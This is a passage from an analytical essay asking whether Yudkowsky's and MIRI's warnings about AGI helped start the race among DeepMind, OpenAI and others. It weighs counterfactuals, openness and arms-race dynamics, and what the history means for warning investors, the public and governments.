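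### Whether Altman was serious

Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment. Huet seems to be the original source for both responses. She thought the tweets, "read a certain way", were trolling. She added that they seemed like rubbing salt in a wound, because Yudkowsky had described crying at night over the creation of OpenAI. But he said this on the Bankless podcast, which came out after the tweet of 3 February, so Altman can't have been responding to it.

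In late February Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, Musk's former partner. Smoking Robot, which wasn't sure the photograph was real, saw a "budding public pissing match" and suspected that Altman was also taking a swipe at Musk, who had been criticising him. Huet took the picture as a sign that the feud might not be very serious, since everyone could still go to the same parties.

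Altman probably meant the argument seriously, since he made the same point about takeoff in an official OpenAI post and again to Fridman. He probably also knew that it would sting, since he didn't have to attach it to Yudkowsky or mention a peace prize.

### Others who blamed the warnings

Altman wasn't the first to connect the warnings with the laboratories. In 2021 Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed a view held by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and Yudkowsky influenced many of them.)

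Berger offered Nielsen's claim as an example of how well-meaning people might do harm by drawing attention to a risk, and said he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with it much. He did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad. The subject was uncomfortable for him because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

The dates don't quite fit Nielsen's version. Effective altruism only got its name in 2011, the year after DeepMind's founding, so any credit or blame for DeepMind belongs mostly to Yudkowsky's institute and the people around it. The claim is more plausible for OpenAI. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum soon cited Berger's remark alongside Yudkowsky's 2021 tweet condemning OpenAI's launch. The writer argued that if Yudkowsky meant the tweet, he couldn't blame only Musk, since even a small part in making AI safety popular would outweigh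 any good the movement had done.

Goertzel's account of how the warnings worked is less flattering than Altman's. In September 2026 Goertzel wrote that once Bostrom's book had alarmed Musk, Musk "pivoted to trying to build said AGI himself" and to control as much of it as he could. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just called on the leading laboratories to slow down, and Altman and Musk were among those who supported him. Goertzel thought that sincere worry was once again "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest".

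Goertzel's account fits Musk's attempt in 2017 to get control of OpenAI. It also explains how a warning about AGI could speed up its development, by giving an ambitious man a noble reason to do what he might have wanted to do anyway. But Musk was worried before he read Bostrom's book, so Goertzel overstates the book's influence. Goertzel has also spent decades trying to build AGI himself, so he has an obvious interest in showing that warnings about it did harm.

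Thiel makes almost the opposite complaint, that the people he had paid to speed AI up had turned against it. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post published four days before Altman's tweet, transcribes part of a talk he gave at the Oxford Union. Thiel remembered the institute as "accelerationist" and utopian, though it thought some care was needed along the way. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and it had "devolved into" something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". He took Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post as confirmation that they had become Luddites.

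Thiel's view later hardened. In a September 2025 lecture, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, which reports the remark, points out that Thiel helped make Yudkowsky's career.

Thiel doesn't say the institute sped AGI up, but his memory of it is useful evidence. Yudkowsky had given up on building superintelligence as fast as possible before Thiel's first donation in 2005. Thiel knew about the safety worry, because in the same talk he recalled people saying they would have to work really hard to make AI friendly. He still thought he was paying for faster progress, and five years later he put money into DeepMind.

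## Whether the race would have come anyway and whether it was made worse

Both Altman, who thanked Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's critics assume that he and MIRI changed what happened. Their counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. It could be small, because much of the research behind today's AI came from people who paid them no attention.

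### Whether the race would have started without them

Google started Google Brain, its neural network research team, in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and tiny. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote out.) In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed about 15% of the time and the runner-up about 26%. According to Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, one key breakthrough was that AlexNet could be trained on a GPU, which gave it far more computing power than older methods had.

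The three researchers formed a company and auctioned it that December. Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind. DeepMind, the only bidder with a link to Yudkowsky, dropped out first. So by the end of 2012, rich companies in two countries were already competing for the people who understood neural networks. In 2017, Google researchers who wanted better machine translation published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model since. MIRI was working on the mathematics of idealised agents at the time and contributed nothing to any of this.

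People could also come to believe in AGI without Yudkowsky's help. Andrew Critch, who later worked at MIRI, writes in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that he became worried in 2010, when Andrew Ng visited Berkeley and convinced him that AGI would arrive in their lifetimes. Ng helped start Google Brain the following year and later compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so he evidently didn't need to fear AGI to work on AI.

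The case for a larger effect is that most of these companies wanted better search, translation and photo tagging, not AGI. Ben Hoffman's April 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described an arms race between DeepMind and OpenAI. A reader objected that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu all had groups older than OpenAI, but also said that telling people in the field you work on AGI "mostly just sounds silly and pretentious". The aim wasn't unheard of, since Facebook's laboratory publicly said it sought "systems with human level intelligence". Still, if working on AGI sounded silly in 2017, it must have sounded sillier in 2010, when DeepMind's founders sought out Peter Thiel.

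OpenAI is the better example of a company that changed the course of the field. Its researchers took Google's transformer and trained larger and larger versions of it, while Google built a chatbot but held it back from general release. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Just Pivot to AI* wrote that the scaling hypothesis had "remained a Thielian secret" until OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though the proof was public. The hypothesis is that the improvement described by the scaling laws will continue, and a secret in Thiel's sense is an important truth that few people believe. If the commenter is right, OpenAI's papers on scaling mattered less than ChatGPT.

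Another forum user, commenting on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that ChatGPT had drawn billions into capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The commenter concluded that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race. But that conclusion depends on whether the race would have happened without the community. ChatGPT's effect on investors is good evidence that OpenAI mattered, but much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky did, because his link to OpenAI was so indirect.

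It's also unclear how much OpenAI's work shortened the wait for AGI. In 2023 Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought they had probably overreacted. One of his readers doubted that OpenAI had sped things up by more than 12 months. The reader's figure seems closer to the truth, because Google had the transformer, the chips and a chatbot, and would presumably have released the chatbot eventually.

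A rough calculation helps with DeepMind, where Yudkowsky's part is clearest. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind had a 70% chance of finding other money a year later. Suppose that in the remaining 30% of cases it failed, and a similar laboratory appeared three years later than DeepMind did. The introduction then brought such a laboratory forward by an average of

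0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 years.

AGI would be delayed by less than the laboratory. Google, the universities and the chip makers would have carried on in the meantime, and the delayed laboratory could have read the resulting papers and bought faster chips. Many of the researchers it eventually hired would have spent the time doing similar work elsewhere. If, again for illustration, the laboratory supplies a quarter of the field's progress towards AGI, losing 1.6 years of its work would set the field back by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 years, so AGI would arrive about five months later.

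This leaves out how others reacted to DeepMind. Andrew Schreiber, replying to Hoffman, argued that OpenAI's part in starting an arms race was "massively dwarfed by AlphaGo", DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in Asia than chess does in the West, and Schreiber expected Asian governments to make sure such a defeat didn't happen again. Another reader said that AlphaGo had been directly cited in connection with a Korean investment in AI. Schreiber meant this as a defence of OpenAI, but it increases DeepMind's share of the responsibility, and Yudkowsky's with it.

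The whole sequence would have slipped by the full 1.6 years only if every later step had depended on DeepMind, and AlexNet and the auction of Hinton's company didn't. The introduction may have affected who joined the race more than when it began. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely to stop Google from owning AGI, and a different laboratory, or DeepMind under a different owner, might not have frightened them enough to do so.

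### Whether the alternative would have been better

In 2023 Alexander described the plan that people worried about AGI had favoured in the early 2010s. DeepMind was ahead, so they would let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. He wrote that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. One reader asked who these people were, since they certainly didn't include Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities. The question is fair, because most of those who could have disrupted the plan had never heard of it.

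Hoffman explains how a rival makes even a careful laboratory more dangerous. A team with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but if it fears that a less careful team is about to finish, it may skip some checks. The other team sees it hurrying, trusts itself more than its rival, and hurries too. This can happen even if neither team is reckless. Hoffman thought it more likely that DeepMind and OpenAI weren't working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would mainly do harm by drawing money and talent away from groups like MIRI. He was probably wrong about their work, which makes his argument about the race more important than he expected.

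In the 2021 LessWrong debate over Yudkowsky's tweet, the tweet's main defender objected to OpenAI's openness as well as to its adding another competitor to the race. OpenAI had promised at its launch that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as quoted by Contrary Research.

Some readers thought publishing would calm a race down. One argued that a laboratory can spend time on alignment if it knows how far along its competitors are and that they will publish, because it will never be more than a few months behind. This reader compared the arrangement to the arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which relied on each side checking what the other was doing, and thought laboratories had to build trust long before AGI was close. The tweet's defender agreed that the leaders should share information near the end, but said they could do so privately, since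 publishing to the whole world brings in new competitors. That seems right, and the treaties support inspections more than publication, since neither country made its warhead designs public.

Somebody else pointed out that OpenAI had less money than DeepMind. If DeepMind had been the first to scale up language models, it might have gone from the first impressive model to AGI more quickly, leaving everyone less time to prepare. The defender conceded that an arms race might have been inevitable, in which case founding OpenAI might not have been bad.

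Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015) makes the most careful case against OpenAI's original plan. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If they are equally capable, Dr. Amoral wins because testing is slow. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her an advantage. She loses that advantage if she publishes her results, because Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI while she is still testing.

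Altman and Musk had said that openness would protect people from a "Dr. Evil" with sole control of a powerful AI. Alexander answers that if anyone at all can control the first superintelligence, humanity will have done better than it should expect. If AI improves slowly and obeys its owners, he argues, a monopoly is bad but survivable, because governments can break up companies and competitors usually catch up, as they did with Microsoft. If AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human in a month, nobody will have time to distribute it fairly. If it improves that fast but stays obedient, Dr. Evil is a real danger, which is a reason not to publish research he could use.

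The argument depends heavily on speed, and AI has not jumped from cow-level intelligence to superintelligence in a month. Companies have sold many generations of systems in between. Alexander also played down the danger of monopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and now one of the best-known critics of the AI companies, told Rodriguez that a few companies running millions of copies of their best AIs could leave about ten minds deciding almost everything. But he added that nobody can yet choose those minds' values, because the alignment problem isn't solved. This was Alexander's other point, and slower progress doesn't refute it.

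OpenAI never fully carried out the plan that Alexander attacked. Some of Hoffman's readers already said in 2017 that the "Open" was only a name, and OpenAI didn't release the weights of GPT-3, the numbers needed to run a copy. The criticism that still applies is mainly that OpenAI added another competitor.

The cooperation Yudkowsky mourned would probably have broken down even without OpenAI. Even Alexander, writing days after the launch, had heard from people in the field that competition was already increasing, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who had fallen behind. A reader in the 2021 debate noted that countries only "kinda sorta" cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and expected cooperation on AI to be harder because AI was cheap to develop. AI has since become very expensive to develop, which should make cooperation easier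 because fewer companies can afford to compete.

Kokotajlo's account also makes the earlier arrangement look fragile. He said in 2025, as Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google* reports, that Demis Hassabis's plan to reach AGI first with Google's resources collapsed because OpenAI's founders didn't trust Hassabis, and that some of their own colleagues later left to form Anthropic. A plan for one careful laboratory works only if others who could start one trust whoever is in charge. Google's purchase of DeepMind had made such trust much less likely before OpenAI existed.

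Trust may still have been worth pursuing, however. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper that models two firms mathematically. Each can stop or keep racing. At middling levels of trust, two outcomes are stable: both firms stop at once, or both race to disaster. At high levels, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes tiny, and it falls with the square of the odds that they are rational, so doubling those odds cuts the chance to roughly a quarter. If AI was in the middle range in 2015, which nobody has shown, starting a rival laboratory out of suspicion could have tipped it toward the race.

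The other defence is that somebody was going to lead the race, and it's better for the leaders to fear what they are building. A LessWrong reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky's pessimism made this argument in 2023. The reader said that ten years earlier they had expected AGI to come from finance or from "blind mercenary orgs" like Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and credited Yudkowsky with changing the path. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch also defends OpenAI. He thinks it reduced the danger on balance by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, so that the public could argue about something concrete. Even so, he gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years.

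Some recent evidence suggests that it helps to have worried people inside the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The staff of an ordinary software company would be unlikely to ask for this.

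But worried leaders have not kept AGI away from the companies the LessWrong reader feared. Google owns DeepMind, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money. Critch wanted regulators to bar Microsoft from training large models at all. A laboratory also has to attract investors and talented staff, which is hard if its leaders say too loudly that everyone should stop.

Fear can make leaders less careful, too. The podcast episode *Speedrun* portrays Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as each believing that only he could build AGI safely before somebody else built it dangerously. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is far off, but he argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who believe humanity's fate rests on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do on the way.

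Leaders worried about AI risk are probably better than indifferent ones if the number of laboratories stays the same, but the number grew. Each time some of these people stopped trusting the others, they started another company, so the benefit of a more careful leader has to be weighed against the pressure from one more competitor.

### What the history means for warning people

To warn technologists and investors that AGI could kill everyone, Yudkowsky first had to persuade them that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. A listener can believe this but dismiss the danger, or accept the danger too and decide that he had better build AGI himself. Most listeners did neither, and some became alignment researchers. But a few founders and a willing investor can start a laboratory, and a thousand cautious employees can't stop the race by signing a letter, so a few listeners who respond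 by building AGI can outweigh many who heed the warning.

This is a reason to be careful about introductions and fundraising, more than a reason never to talk to researchers. Keeping quiet around them or insulting them can also do harm. Critch says that between about 2015 and 2020, safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, and he partly blames them for the poor quality of LeCun's later views on the danger. LeCun might have reached those views anyway, but it would have been more sensible to be polite to him.

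The public is a safer audience and may need less persuading. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous AI, and that recent progress might have led the Pope and the United Nations to worry about it without any AI safety movement. If so, campaigners deserve less credit for public concern and have less to fear from adding to it. But in its recent campaign MIRI also tells voters what to ask for, which the films did not do.

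Governments are harder to classify, because they can fund superintelligence as well as forbid it. The commenter who blamed the safety community for the race mentioned a Peking University professor who had just told a Communist Party conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. Politicians had taken the warnings seriously and still wanted to win. In 2026 US senator Mark Warner said that "America does need to win the AI race", though not with "no guardrails at all". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes him alongside two members of Congress who had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act for models that go rogue.

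Alexander once gave a reason for American laboratories to keep racing, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises. He argued that safety campaigners have most influence in the United States, so they would mainly slow down American laboratories and leave the outcome to less careful developers elsewhere. Grace (2026) disputes the assumption behind this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that AI is not clearly an arms race because going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. People can race for a prize that isn't worth winning, and if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing.

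What governments hear therefore matters a great deal. Officials who learn only that superintelligence would be powerful have the same reason to hurry that OpenAI's founders had in 2015. Believing that it would also obey nobody would give them a reason to stop, provided they could check that their rivals had stopped too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose something similar in "AI 2040", a plan they discussed with Lawfare. The United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research so that neither felt it had to race. Clark likewise thinks a slowdown would require companies to share information about their work and let others verify it, much as countries did in nuclear arms control.
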